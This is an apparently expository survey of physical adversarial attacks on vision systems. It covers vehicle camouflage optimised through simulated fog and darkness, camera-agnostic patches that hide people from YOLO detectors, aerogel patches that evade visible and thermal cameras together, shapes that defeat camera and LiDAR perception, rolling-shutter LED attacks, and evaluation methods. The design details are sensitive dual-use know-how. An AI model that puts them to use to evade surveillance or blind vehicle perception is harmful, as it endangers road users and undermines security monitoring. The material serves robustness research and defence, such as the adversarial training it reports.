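Most of this work uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine. It can paint a car, move the camera and change the weather, but it doesn't provide gradients, so an attacker can see that a texture failed in fog but not which of its cells to change.

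Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues (*CAMOU*, 2019) got around this by training a neural network to imitate the simulator and the detector together. Given a camouflage pattern, the network predicts how well the detector will find the car. They alternated between improving the network and searching for the pattern with the lowest predicted score. Only the network was differentiable. Liu and colleagues object that its predictions can differ from what a renderer would produce.

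*Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) describes a black-box alternative, a genetic algorithm that tests patterns directly in CARLA. Stretching a small pattern over the car blurred the pattern and weakened the attack, so the method enlarges it into hard-edged blocks and repeats them.

FCA replaced the search with a neural renderer, a program that draws a 3D model and provides approximate gradients for its surface. Wang and colleagues drew the car from the same viewpoint as a CARLA image and pasted it over the original:

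m·O + (1 − m)·I

O is the newly drawn car, I is the CARLA image, and the mask m is 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere. The gradient now reaches the texture, but the renderer uses its own light source, so the pasted car looks bright and clear even when the background is a foggy night.

*DTA* (2022) introduced a learned renderer, a network trained to reproduce what the simulator does to a car's colours. It renders shadows and the transparent windscreen correctly, and it is differentiable, so the optimiser can take shading into account. *ACTIVE* (2023) builds on this approach by projecting the pattern onto the car more accurately. However, both methods repeat a square tile, and Zhou and colleagues point out that neither varied the weather when making its pattern.

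### What weather does to painted colours

In fog, a camera receives

J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the colour of the paint in clear air, A is the colour of the fog, d is the distance, and β measures how strongly the fog scatters light. A fraction t of the light from the paint gets through the fog, and scattered daylight makes up the rest.

In dense fog (β = 0.05 per metre), two blocks of paint that differ by 100 brightness levels in clear air differ by 61 levels at 10 metres, 22 at 30 metres and 2 at about 78 metres. Between 10 and 30 metres, each block also shrinks to a third of its width in the image. Larger blocks offset the shrinkage but not the loss of contrast, because fog removes the same share of contrast from coarse and fine patterns.

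Fog also hides the car's own outline, so a test in fog needs a car without camouflage as its baseline.

Other conditions change the colours in different ways:

- A shadow darkens part of the car and adds an edge that isn't in the pattern.
- Low sun tints the paint, lengthens shadows and can shine straight into the lens.
- A wet panel reflects the sky and street like a poor mirror, and the reflections move with the camera.
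- At night, the camera collects fewer photons. A pixel that records N photons varies randomly by about √N, which is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100.

Fog, shadows and reflections all fit the same formula, where each pixel value J becomes aJ + k. In fog, a is t and k is A(1 − t). A shadow lowers a, and a reflection raises k. A raindrop on the lens doesn't fit the formula, because it bends light from one part of the scene into pixels that should show another.

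This formula is easy to differentiate, like the brightness changes simulated for the turtle, but it is hard to find a and k for every pixel on a curved car. Zhou and colleagues considered photographing real cars in different weather, but that is expensive, the weather is unpredictable, and someone has to separate the car from the background in each picture, so they used CARLA instead.

### A renderer that reproduces fog and darkness

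RAUCA, developed by Zhou and colleagues, uses a neural renderer to draw the car in neutral light. A second network takes CARLA's image of a white car in the same position and weather and produces two maps. The method multiplies the drawn car by one map, pixel by pixel, and adds the other. To train the second network, they compared its results with CARLA's images of the car in nine colours.

The two maps don't depend on the texture, so the gradient for each cell is scaled by a. This is a drawback in fog, because the views that obscure the pattern most have the least influence on it. Other things being equal, a cell seen through 30 metres of the fog described above gets only 22% of the gradient it would get in clear air.

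For the optimisation, Zhou and colleagues combined four sun angles with four fog densities, and rendered the car in 20 places from 128 camera positions between 5 and 20 metres away. They then tested separately what the weather and the renderer contributed. The figures are YOLO v3's average precision on the simulated car, which was 70% without camouflage, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Renderer used for optimisation | One weather setting | Sixteen settings |
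|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural renderer | 60% | 64% |
| RAUCA's renderer | 42% | 30% |

Adding weather improved the attack only when the renderer could show it on the car. With the ordinary renderer, it made the attack slightly worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the clear car stood out unnaturally against the foggy or dark background, which misdirected the optimisation. Sampling more conditions in EOT can therefore weaken an attack if the simulation gets them wrong.

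Two of the four sun angles put the sun below the horizon, where CARLA is dark either way, and the lowest daytime angle was 30 degrees, so low sun was not covered. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues replaced one of the night-time angles with a low sun at 10 degrees in a later version, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024). They also gave the simulated car the surface of a sticker instead of paint, to match the material they would use on real models.

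Zhou and colleagues also tested the original texture in 16 simulated conditions that it hadn't been optimised for, including a rainy night and a dust storm. They report that it worked better there than in the conditions it was optimised for, which is true by small margins for five of the six detectors. For the sixth, YOLO v3, average precision on the camouflaged car rose from 30% to 37%. It also rose from 70% to 81% on the plain car, so the new conditions were probably easier for that detector. Relative to the plain car, the attack was about equally strong in both sets of conditions.

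### Scale models and a smoke machine

For the physical tests, Zhou and colleagues stuck printed textures onto 1:12 models of an Audi and photographed them with a phone. They took 144 pictures of each car at each time of day, on an asphalt road and in an open square, and 120 more in artificial fog. These are YOLO v3's average precision scores:

| Texture | Noon | Afternoon | Night | Artificial fog |
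|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 82.0% | 72.8% | 72.1% |
| DAS | 77.8% | 78.1% | 67.0% | 79.3% |
| FCA | 48.8% | 54.7% | 46.2% | 47.3% |
| DTA | 38.2% | 43.8% | 37.9% | 15.8% |
| ACTIVE | 25.3% | 26.4% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| RAUCA | 25.2% | 19.1% | 13.7% | 20.0% |

At noon, RAUCA and ACTIVE were equally effective. At night, RAUCA lowered the score by 59 points compared with the plain car, and ACTIVE by 49. Optimising for darkness may explain RAUCA's larger effect, although the two textures also differ in other ways.

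The fog results are harder to interpret. DTA and ACTIVE both beat RAUCA, even though only RAUCA had been optimised for fog. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of keeping the fog equally dense for every car. The DAS results support that explanation, because the detector found the DAS car more reliably than the plain one in fog but not in any of the time-of-day tests. The 120 photographs also cover only 24 camera angles, with five consecutive shots from each.

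Artificial fog also has to match the scale of the model. Contrast depends on β times d, so reproducing a full-size scene at one-twelfth the distance requires fog twelve times as dense. Zhou and colleagues don't report a density, so we can't match their test to a particular visibility on a road. In the daylight and night tests, the stated camera distances of 5 to 15 cm correspond to just 0.6 to 1.8 metres from a real car.

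The later version of RAUCA shows how much these results depend on the test. Zhou and colleagues took 576 photographs of each model car in sunlight, shadow and dim light, and ran six detectors on them. The improved texture reduced average precision from 92% to 45%, compared with a reduction from 73% to 8% in simulated weather that it hadn't been optimised for. But in the first study, the scale models were easier to attack than the simulated cars, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to their choice of camera angles. YOLO v3's score for a model car with the original RAUCA camouflage was 19.5% in the first study and 34.9% in the second.

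Neither study photographed a car in natural rain, fog or snow. The fog came from a smoke machine on a desktop, and the rain was simulated in CARLA. Zhao and colleagues tested full-size road signs outdoors in sun and cloud. Jia and colleagues did the same and also tested at night. These road-sign tests therefore provide better evidence about light than about weather.

### Vehicle camouflage in 2025 and 2026

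Simulated weather can also be too easy. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports tests in five conditions modelled on those of Zhou and colleagues. For a car without camouflage, YOLO v3's average precision was 92.3% at noon, 90.2% at sunset, 92.3% at night, 79.0% in fog and 94.0% in rain. Only the fog made the car noticeably harder to detect. Because the detector did at least as well in rain and at night as at noon, the test is probably a poor guide to performance in heavy rain or on noisy night-time images.

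Liu and colleagues tried to make the simulated car more realistic by combining two renderers. One simulates light accurately but has no usable gradient, so they used it for the surroundings and the parts of the car without camouflage. A simpler, differentiable renderer drew the camouflaged panels, with random changes in brightness and contrast. The glass, tyres and backgrounds are therefore realistic, but the lighting is still simplified on the camouflaged panels, where realism matters most. It leaves out effects such as the reflection of the sky in a wet door.

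R-PGA, by Lou and colleagues, addressed this more directly with relightable 3D Gaussian splatting. Gaussian splatting represents an object as many small, soft-edged blobs fitted to photographs. A relightable version models the surface separately from the light falling on it, so the lighting can change.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) presents a method that edits photographs so that a car blends into its surroundings or picks up visual themes from the scene. The results look less suspicious to people, but the paper acknowledges that the method doesn't explicitly model the car's 3D shape, its materials or changes in viewpoint. A pattern matched to one background also loses that advantage when the car drives somewhere else.

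### Attacks made of light

Some attacks use light as the pattern. Wei and colleagues list five of these, including projected images, laser beams and shadows, separately from vehicle textures. Ambient light affects these attacks very differently from how it affects paint.

If one block of paint reflects 60% of the light that falls on it and its neighbour reflects 20%, the first is three times as bright as the second both at noon and under a street lamp. The camera's exposure setting makes up for much of the change in overall brightness. A projector, however, adds a fixed amount of light. Adding 1,000 lux makes a surface only 1% brighter in direct sunlight of about 100,000 lux, but about 100 times as bright on a street lit at 10 lux.

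A projected pattern works best in the dark, where camera noise degrades painted patterns most. A cast shadow needs strong light from one direction, so it fades under cloud. It also moves with the sun, at about 15 degrees an hour. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, note that such attacks typically require controlled or low light, and rate their persistence as low. They propose road-sign patterns that resemble cracks, rust and peeling paint, which would remain until someone repaired the sign.

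An attacker can depend less on ambient light by moving the light source to the camera. Han, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?*, put a transparent display in front of the lens and modelled how its colours would appear in the captured image. They varied the simulated light when making the patterns, and report that the attack worked in a wider range of lighting than earlier physical attacks. But the attacker needs access to the victim's camera, and the display uses input from a second sensor to show the right pattern for each object.

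## Keeping a pattern effective when the camera changes

An attacker usually has no access to the victim's camera and may not know which model it is. A patch that worked on one phone's camera may later appear in front of a surveillance camera with a different lens, sensor and software.

### What differs between cameras

The lens blurs fine detail, usually more towards the corners of the picture. Each point on the sensor behind the lens sits under a red, green or blue filter and records only that colour. Filters from different makers pass slightly different ranges of light, so two inks that give equal readings on one sensor can give different readings on another. The exposure setting controls how much light the sensor collects, and less light means noisier readings.

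The image signal processor then estimates each pixel's two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. This step, called demosaicing, can create false colours where a pattern changes from one pixel to the next. Noise reduction removes faint texture along with the noise. White balance multiplies the colour channels by different amounts so that a white sheet comes out white. A tone curve brightens darker areas, and sharpening exaggerates edges. Compression then discards fine detail, especially in colour, and resizing blends neighbouring pixels.

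Suppose two printed blocks give raw red readings of 0.2 and 0.4, where 1 is the highest value the camera can record. A common tone curve raises each value to the power 1/2.2, and the camera then scales the result to 0–255. Some cameras also add contrast with an S-shaped curve such as 3v² − 2v³, where v is the value on the 0–1 scale.

| Processing | Darker block | Lighter block | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
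| Tone curve only | 123 | 168 | 45 |
| Red gain of 2, then tone curve | 168 | 230 | 62 |
| Red gain of 3, then tone curve | 202 | 255 | 53 |
| Tone curve, then S-curve | 120 | 186 | 66 |

With a gain of 3, the lighter block goes over the maximum and the camera clips it, which removes part of the difference.

Athalye and colleagues simulated colour changes for the turtle by multiplying each channel and adding a constant. That allows for modest errors in white balance, but only roughly for a tone curve, which stretches some parts of the range more than others. It doesn't allow for demosaicing, noise reduction or sharpening, which all depend on neighbouring pixels. Optimising through the real processor is also difficult because, as *All You Need is RAW* (2021) explains, hardware processors consist of proprietary units that provide no gradients and behave in ways unknown to the user.

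### One classifier behind four processors

Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, tried to fool a classifier behind one camera image processor but not behind others. They showed 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a monitor, photographed them, and added perturbations to the raw sensor readings. They ran the altered readings through two hardware processors, the ARM Mali C71 and Movidius Myriad 2, and two simple software ones. No physical object carried the perturbations, so the test isolates the effect of the processing.

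To get gradients, the researchers trained a neural network to imitate each processor. The first networks produced convincing images but often gave the optimiser poor gradients, so the researchers retrained them on perturbed versions of the pictures they wanted to attack.

A perturbation made for one processor produced the target label on that processor in 93.5% to 98.2% of cases. When other processors handled the same altered readings, the classifier mislabelled them in only 14.5% to 40.4% of cases, with one exception: perturbations made for one software processor still caused errors 94.3% of the time on the other software processor. The drop in targeted success is probably larger than the difference between these figures, because the results for other processors count any wrong label.

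Phan and colleagues then made the attack deliberately specific to one processor by minimising

J(f(x + δ), y*) + Σ J(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x))

The first term pushes the classifier towards the target label y* when its input comes from the chosen processor. Each of the other terms penalises any change in the classifier's output when the input comes from a different processor. The attack still succeeded at least 92.2% of the time on the chosen processor, while no more than 4.8% of the altered readings fooled the classifier when any other processor was used.

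They also targeted a specific lens, this time by altering the picture on the monitor. About 90% of the attacks worked through that lens, but fewer than 10% worked through another lens with the same processor. The camera stood on a tripod facing the screen, so the test covered only one very favourable view. Both experiments searched for patterns that exploit differences between cameras, so an ordinary patch may be much less sensitive to those differences.

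### A patch for six cameras

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) wanted a patch that would hide a person from YOLO v5 whichever camera took the image. They had white-box access to the detector but treated the camera as a black box.

Wei and colleagues simulate the image signal processor with a U-Net, a neural network that turns one image into another. They trained it on 2,270 pairs of images from an open-source processor simulator. The network takes an image and six numbers between 0 and 1, which they list as settings for gamma (the tone curve), colour correction, brightness and contrast, hue and saturation, and two kinds of filtering. Changing these numbers imitates a different camera, and the network's output is differentiable with respect to both the patch and the settings.

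If P is the patch, Θ the six settings and L the detector's error, the objective is

maximise over P the minimum over Θ of L(P, Θ)

The optimiser alternates between improving the patch for 20 steps with the camera settings fixed and searching for the settings that weaken it most for 20 steps with the patch fixed. This is the same worst-case objective as before, applied to camera settings instead of viewing angles. The simulation is incomplete because only the patch goes through the camera stand-in before the software pastes it onto a person, so the optimiser never processes the patch's edges together with the surrounding clothing.

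For the physical test, one person carried each printed patch and another stood nearby without one. Wei and colleagues took 20 photographs of each patch per device, over four sessions. These are the percentages in which YOLO v5 missed the carrier:

| Patch | Sony α7R4 | Canon DS126231 | iPhone 15 | Redmi K20 | Huawei P50 | Samsung S22 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
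| Thys and colleagues' patch | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 17.5 |
| T-SEA, a 2023 patch | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| New patch, no stand-in | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 70.0 |
| New patch, random camera settings | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 68.3 |
| New patch, full method | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 95.8 |

The noise patch never hid anyone, so covering part of the body doesn't explain the results. The threshold was also strict, because the carrier counted as hidden only if the detector's confidence fell below 0.25.

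Random camera settings, which amount to EOT over cameras, worked no better than leaving the camera out. The gain came from searching for the worst settings, which succeeded 115 times out of 120, compared with 82 for random settings. That difference is too large to be chance. *AdvScene* also found that simulated camera degradation alone added little.

The camera model accounts for less than half of the new patch's lead over the earlier patches, since the new patch already averaged 70% without one. Thys and colleagues designed their original patch for YOLO v2, so the change of detector may explain part of the difference. T-SEA looked strong in digital tests because it sharply lowered average precision, but it did so partly by making the detector draw many false boxes, and the detector often still found the person.

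The table is weaker evidence that success depends on the device. If the patch made without the stand-in had the same true success rate on all six devices, chance would produce a spread at least as wide as 55% to 85% about a third of the time. Individual scenes show clearer differences. In one, the detector's confidence score for the person carrying this patch was 0.92 on the Redmi and below 0.25 on the iPhone.

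Image processing changes a patch's effect but doesn't reliably reduce it. Wei and colleagues describe the image signal processor as a natural defender that weakens attacks, but their digital results don't support this. The full method's patch succeeded more often under all four simulated processor settings they report (57.4% to 73.8%) than without a processor (54.4%), and most of the other patches also improved. In the physical test, adding JPEG compression raised the success of the patch made without the stand-in from 70% to 90.8%.

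Training the detector on adversarial patches was a far better defence. Even with training patches made without the camera stand-in, it cut the full method's success rate from 95.8% to 1.7%. Average precision on ordinary images fell by less than a point. So a defender may not need to model every camera either.

The stand-in leaves out exposure time, aperture and sensor sensitivity. In their presentation, Wei and colleagues list lens simulation, industrial cameras and other detectors as future work. The test used six consumer devices and none of the fixed surveillance cameras that someone carrying such a patch would most want to evade.

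### What a thermal camera records

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, which depends on their temperature and material. Two inks on the same shirt are at almost the same temperature and usually emit about equally, so a printed pattern largely disappears in the image. A warm or cold object under the shirt can show up clearly in infrared without changing the colours in an ordinary photograph.

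Earlier attacks on thermal cameras used small bulbs as heat sources or clothing with a pattern like a QR code. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) calls these attacks effective but very complex to make, and notes that attacks designed for one type of sensor don't work well on both visible and infrared sensors.

The outline of an insulating patch, however, is visible to both sensors. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, cut patches from white aerogel, a material that blocks body heat, so that they appear as pale areas in the photograph and as areas of different temperature in the thermal image. In both simulated images, the altered picture is

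x(1 − M) + x̂M

where the mask M is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and x̂ is the material's appearance to that sensor. M is the same for both, so the shape is the only thing left to optimise.

They drew the outline as a smooth curve through movable points and searched for good positions using only the detectors' confidence scores. For each sensor, they measured progress as

d = (clean score − current score) / (clean score − detection threshold)

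A value of 1 means the score has just reached the threshold. The search maximised the smaller of the two values. Suppose both clean scores are 0.9 and the threshold is 0.7. A shape that lowers the visible score to 0.5 but leaves the thermal score unchanged has values of 2 and 0, while one that lowers both scores to 0.7 has values of 1 and 1. Both pairs add up to 2, but the second has the larger minimum. In digital tests, using the minimum raised the share of image pairs in which both detectors missed the person from 50.8% to 73.3%.

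Circles, squares and other simple shapes of the same size in the same places succeeded only 5.2% of the time, so the aerogel's presence alone doesn't explain the effect. But Wei, Huang and colleagues fitted a separate shape to each pair of images, so the digital result isn't evidence that one shape would work on different people. Moving the patches by five pixels lowered the success rate to 55%.

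In physical tests against both sensors, the patches succeeded in 73.5% of frames from straight ahead at 4 metres and 71% at 6 metres. Success fell to 67% at 15 degrees to the side and 46.5% at 30 degrees, where the outline looks narrower and starts to turn out of view. It was 61.5% with the person sitting and 57% outdoors. These tests counted a person as hidden if the detection confidence was below 0.7. The six-camera test used a much stricter threshold of 0.25, so the two tests' percentages aren't comparable.

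Another way to attack both sensors is to use a separate material for each. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) puts a cold patch behind a printed poster and optimises the two separately. The poster can use colour, which plain aerogel can't. But the cold patch presumably loses its effect as it warms up, while insulation needs no cooling.

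### Shapes that mislead a camera and LiDAR together

LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, producing a cloud of points on the surfaces around it. Paint can change the strength of a reflection but hardly moves the points. (Printed stripes can mislead a stereo camera, which estimates distance by matching two ordinary images.) Changing an object's shape moves the LiDAR points and changes the object's outline and shading in a photograph.

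Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, designed objects that a self-driving car's camera and LiDAR models would both miss. They started with a traffic cone, bench or toy car and moved points on its surface by up to 2 cm in each dimension. They averaged over rotations and positions, as in expectation over transformation (EOT), and rendered each version as both a camera image and a LiDAR point cloud. They didn't change the colours because that would make the object more conspicuous and harder to print.

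The main obstacle was that many LiDAR models divide space into cells and work with totals, such as the number of points in each cell. Because a point is either inside a cell or outside it, a tiny change in shape usually leaves the count unchanged and occasionally makes it jump, so the count gives no useful gradient. Cao and colleagues replaced the jump with a steep but smooth curve. In their worked example, ordinary interpolation counts a point as only 0.504 inside the cell that contains it, while the steep curve gives almost exactly 1.

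The altered cone evaded both models in all 100 simulated scenes, while a cone with random bumps of about the same average size did so in 8%. Averaging over positions and rotations raised the success rate from about 80% to between 95.5% and 96.6% in three distance bands from 5 to 35 metres, and the rate did not fall at longer range. However, the car was never more than 10 cm to either side of the line to the cone.

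The physical evidence covers much less. Cao and colleagues tested a full-size object early in the project, but only with LiDAR. The LiDAR model found an ordinary 75 cm box in 84 of 99 frames and the altered, 3D-printed cube in 1 of 108. They later lost access to the test vehicle, so they tested the camera and LiDAR together indoors, using a cone at 1:6.67 scale, an iPhone 8 Plus as the camera and a smaller LiDAR. The models missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions and found an ordinary cone at 19. These positions correspond to 3 to 3.5 metres from a real car. Cao and colleagues give the braking distance at 25 mph as 7 metres, so the joint test doesn't cover the distances at which a car at that speed would still have time to stop.

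### Attacks tied to one camera's timing

Some attacks rely on exactly the kind of camera difference that a persistent pattern has to withstand. Most consumer cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes each row of pixels slightly later than the one above. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, lit objects with LEDs that flicker too fast for people to notice but leave coloured stripes in such a camera's images. If reading one row takes time r and the exposure lasts e, row y receives the average of the light signal over the interval

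from t₀ + (y − 1)r to t₀ + (y − 1)r + e

The attacker therefore has to match the signal to the camera's row timing. A camera that reads rows twice as fast would record stripes twice as many rows wide.

Exposure time matters even more, because each row averages the light it receives during the exposure. If a camera has 1,080 rows and reads one every 10 microseconds, an exposure of 1/750 of a second averages the light over about 133 row times, so broad stripes remain visible. An exposure of 1/60 of a second averages it over about 1,667, more than the whole frame takes to read, and the stripes mostly disappear. Sayles and colleagues made a classifier label a coffee mug as perfume in up to 84% of images under varied conditions, and their attack worked best at exposures shorter than 1/750 of a second. Automatic cameras use such short exposures mainly in bright surroundings, where the LEDs contribute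 a smaller share of the light.

Optimising a rolling-shutter attack over viewpoints, ambient light and the signal's unknown starting point can keep it working when those change, but it still depends on the camera. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) reports a rolling-shutter attack reproduced on seven cameras, with the timings inferred from each camera's technical specifications. The method transfers between cameras, but the attacker has to know the camera and adjust the signal to it.

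A sticker on the lens is even more closely tied to one device. *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) describes a translucent strip whose position, colour, width and transparency the attacker optimises. The strip is in every picture the camera takes, so the attacker doesn't have to alter any object in the scene, but it has no effect on other cameras.

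## Mapping where a fixed patch works in a reconstructed scene

Wei and colleagues took 20 photographs of each patch with each of their six cameras. That was enough to compare patches, but not to find the distance or angle at which any of them stopped working. *AdvScene*, by Xiaoyong Yuan and Lan Zhang, is an attempt to measure that boundary. Write θ for a viewing condition, and let S(θ) be 1 if the attack succeeds under that condition and 0 if it fails. The patch's operational envelope is then

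E = {θ in Θ : S(θ) = 1}

where Θ contains every condition the tester considers. In *AdvScene*, θ has nine components. Three give the direction in which the camera points, three give its position relative to the object, and three give its zoom and the horizontal and vertical shift of the image. Mapping E takes many images of one patch in one place, with the tester in control of each component.

### Photographs, simulators and pasted patches

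Collections of real photographs are realistic, but nobody can move the camera afterwards. For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) gave each of 20 volunteers three printed patches, 10 inches (25 cm) across, to photograph in at least five public places. They had designed the patches to make a detector report an object that wasn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. The volunteers took 1,011 photographs of 60 patches, with a median of 15 per patch. Five distances, five angles and three kinds of light make 75 combinations, so 15 photographs are too few to map the range of conditions in which a patch works.

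These are the results for patches tested on the detector they were made for:

| Detector | Target object reported, digital images | Target object reported, photographs | Any object reported, digital images | Any object reported, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

The patches were much less effective when printed and photographed, probably mostly because they were smaller in the frame. A patch filled 5% to 25% of each digital image but typically about 2% of each photograph. When the patch filled less than 10% of the image, Faster R-CNN reported the target object in 7% of digital images and 15% of photographs. SSD and RetinaNet did so in 3% and 5% of those digital images and 1% of the photographs.

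Braunegg and colleagues couldn't measure viewing angles as the volunteers took the pictures, so annotators judged them afterwards. Only 15 photographs showed a patch from more than 45 degrees to the side. No detector reported the target object in any of them, but Faster R-CNN reported some object in seven of the nine that showed patches made for it. Braunegg and colleagues conclude that steeply angled patches did best when detecting any object counts as success, but so few photographs are weak evidence for that.

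Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, covered far more scenes by drawing patches onto existing street photographs. For each of 14,651 real signs, they worked out how a patch on the sign would be tilted and lit. The tilt comes from reference points on the sign's outline. For the light, they change the patch's colours P to

αP + β

where β is the 20th percentile of the sign's own pixel values and α is the gap between the 20th and 80th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.2 and 0.6, a black cell becomes 0.2 and a white one 0.6. They chose these methods by comparing drawn patches with printed ones in 44 pairs of photographs.

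Leaving out the lighting step raised the attack's success rate by 23 percentage points against the YOLOF detector and by 14 against Faster R-CNN, presumably because the pasted colours were brighter than real ones would have been. Simpler tests overstated success even more. Against Faster R-CNN, 10-inch patches succeeded 73% of the time when made and tested on synthetic signs, but 39% of the time when made and tested on the real signs. Because each image fixes the camera's position, Hingun and colleagues can measure how a patch does on thousands of signs, but not how it does on one sign as a car approaches.

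In a simulator, the tester can move the camera freely. *PADetBench* (2024) compares 23 attacks on 48 detectors under the same conditions, but on streets in the CARLA simulator, so its results don't describe any particular real junction. *Enhancing real-world adversarial patches through 3D modeling of complex target scenes* (2022) comes closer to a real location. It uses 3D modelling to make a patch for an everyday scene and test it digitally and in the real world.

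The easiest method is to warp a flat picture of the patch and paste it into an image. EOT usually does this during optimisation, and testers often evaluate the finished patch the same way. However, a real patch 20 cm wide looks only about 5 cm wide from 75 degrees to the side, and a camera beyond 90 degrees can't see it at all. If a pasted patch keeps too much of its frontal appearance, the model gets a clearer view of the pattern than a real camera would provide.

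### Attaching a patch to a 3D scene

Yuan and Zhang photograph a real scene from many positions and rebuild it from soft-edged blobs using Gaussian splatting, the technique Lou and colleagues used for cars. They choose one picture, called the anchor view, and optimise a patch on an object in it. They then attach the patch to the object in the 3D scene, move the virtual camera without changing the patch, and run the classifier or detector on each rendered image.

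Attaching the patch is difficult because only the anchor view shows it. Many arrangements of blobs would reproduce that view, including a coloured film floating in front of the object, but these arrangements would look different from other positions. Yuan and Zhang recolour the blobs that form the object's surface but keep them in place. They add new blobs for fine detail, starting them on a plane fitted to the front of the object and limiting how far each can slide along the surface or lift off it. In other views, they penalise changes outside the area where the patch's blobs appear.

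Without the new blobs, the patch's colour error at the anchor view rose from 0.127 to 0.333, so the old blobs couldn't reproduce the pattern by themselves. But the depth error in other views fell from 0.124 to 0.046, which suggests the new blobs made the surface less accurate.

### Comparing the renders with real photographs

To check the method, Yuan and Zhang printed patches for seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. Each patch was meant to make a Vision Transformer classifier give one chosen wrong label. They took an average of about 305 photographs per scene, estimated the camera's position for each one, and rendered the 3D scene from the same position. For comparison, they also pasted a warped patch onto a render of the clean scene.

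| Distance | Angle to the side | Printed patch | Pasted patch | *AdvScene* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
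| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The largest error is in the third row. Close to the object and far to the side, the printed patch almost never worked, while the pasted patch succeeded in about 60% of images. A tester who relied on pasting would have greatly overestimated the threat from that position.

Yuan and Zhang summarise the results as 99.30% "consistency" for *AdvScene* and 93.54% for pasting. They calculate consistency as

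1 − |rendered success rate − physical success rate|

The consistency score compares average success rates, not pairs of images, so it would be 100% even if a printed patch worked in half the photographs and its render worked only in the other half. Errors in opposite directions also cancel. The pasted patch did better than the printed one in two rows and worse in six, so its overall average looks reasonable. If each of the eight rows counts equally, the average gap from the physical rate is 6.3 percentage points for *AdvScene* and 19.0 for pasting. *AdvScene* is still clearly closer to the physical results, but not within 1% of them.

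Its predictions were worst beyond 3 metres, where consistency fell to between 82% and 85%. Pasting was closer to the physical result in both of those rows. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction or the camera position affect the classifier more when the object covers fewer pixels, so they limit their main conclusions to near and medium distances.

Beyond 45 degrees, the printed patches succeeded 0.19% of the time from under 1 metre but 66.89% of the time from 1 to 3 metres, the highest rate in the table. One patch on one object would be unlikely to behave like this. The rows may well contain different objects, since people tend to photograph a book from closer than a road sign, and some patches were probably stronger than others. Comparisons within a row are still fair, because all three methods use the same camera positions. But differences between rows don't measure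 how distance or angle affects any one patch.

### Envelopes around objects and beside roads

For the large study, Yuan and Zhang used 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects photographed from many sides, and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs from a Waymo dataset. They varied the nine components of θ one at a time, with 91 values per component and three noise variants per value, for 9 × 91 × 3 = 2,457 views per scene. This samples the envelope along nine lines that cross at the anchor view, but doesn't cover combinations, such as a camera that is both further away and further to the side. Combining only distance and direction at the same resolution would take 91 × 91 = 8,281 views per scene before adding noise.

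They tested attacks on three classifiers and two detectors. When any error counted as a success, or when the aim was to hide an object, they subtracted the failure rate without a patch from the attack's success rate in the same scene. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero had proposed a similar condition-by-condition score in 2019, and warned that it can't distinguish a weak patch from a weak baseline. If a detector already misses 90% of clean signs from some position, even a perfect patch can add only 10 percentage points. The score also still includes failures caused just by covering part of the object.

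In the object scenes, success was highest near the anchor view and dropped as the camera moved closer, further away or to the side. Targeted attacks worked over the narrowest range of views. Rolling the camera about its line of sight reduced success less, because this rotates the patch in the image without shrinking or foreshortening it. Larger patches succeeded more often but failed in the same directions and at the same distances. Round and square patches worked over similar ranges of views.

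The clustering around the anchor view is partly due to how Yuan and Zhang made the patches. They optimised each one from a single picture, with simulated changes of scale from 0.7 to 1.25, equivalent to moving the camera to between about 0.8 and 1.4 times its original distance. Eykholt and colleagues photographed their sign from many distances before making their stickers, and Athalye and colleagues rendered their turtle from every direction. Patches made in those ways might work from a wider range of views.

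The patches also depended heavily on the scene. When Yuan and Zhang moved a patch made for a book in one scene to books in other scenes, the classifier gave the target label hardly more often than it did without a patch. This shows that a patch can keep working within one scene without working in others. Yuan and Zhang had optimised each patch for only one scene, however, so a patch that works on many books may still be possible.

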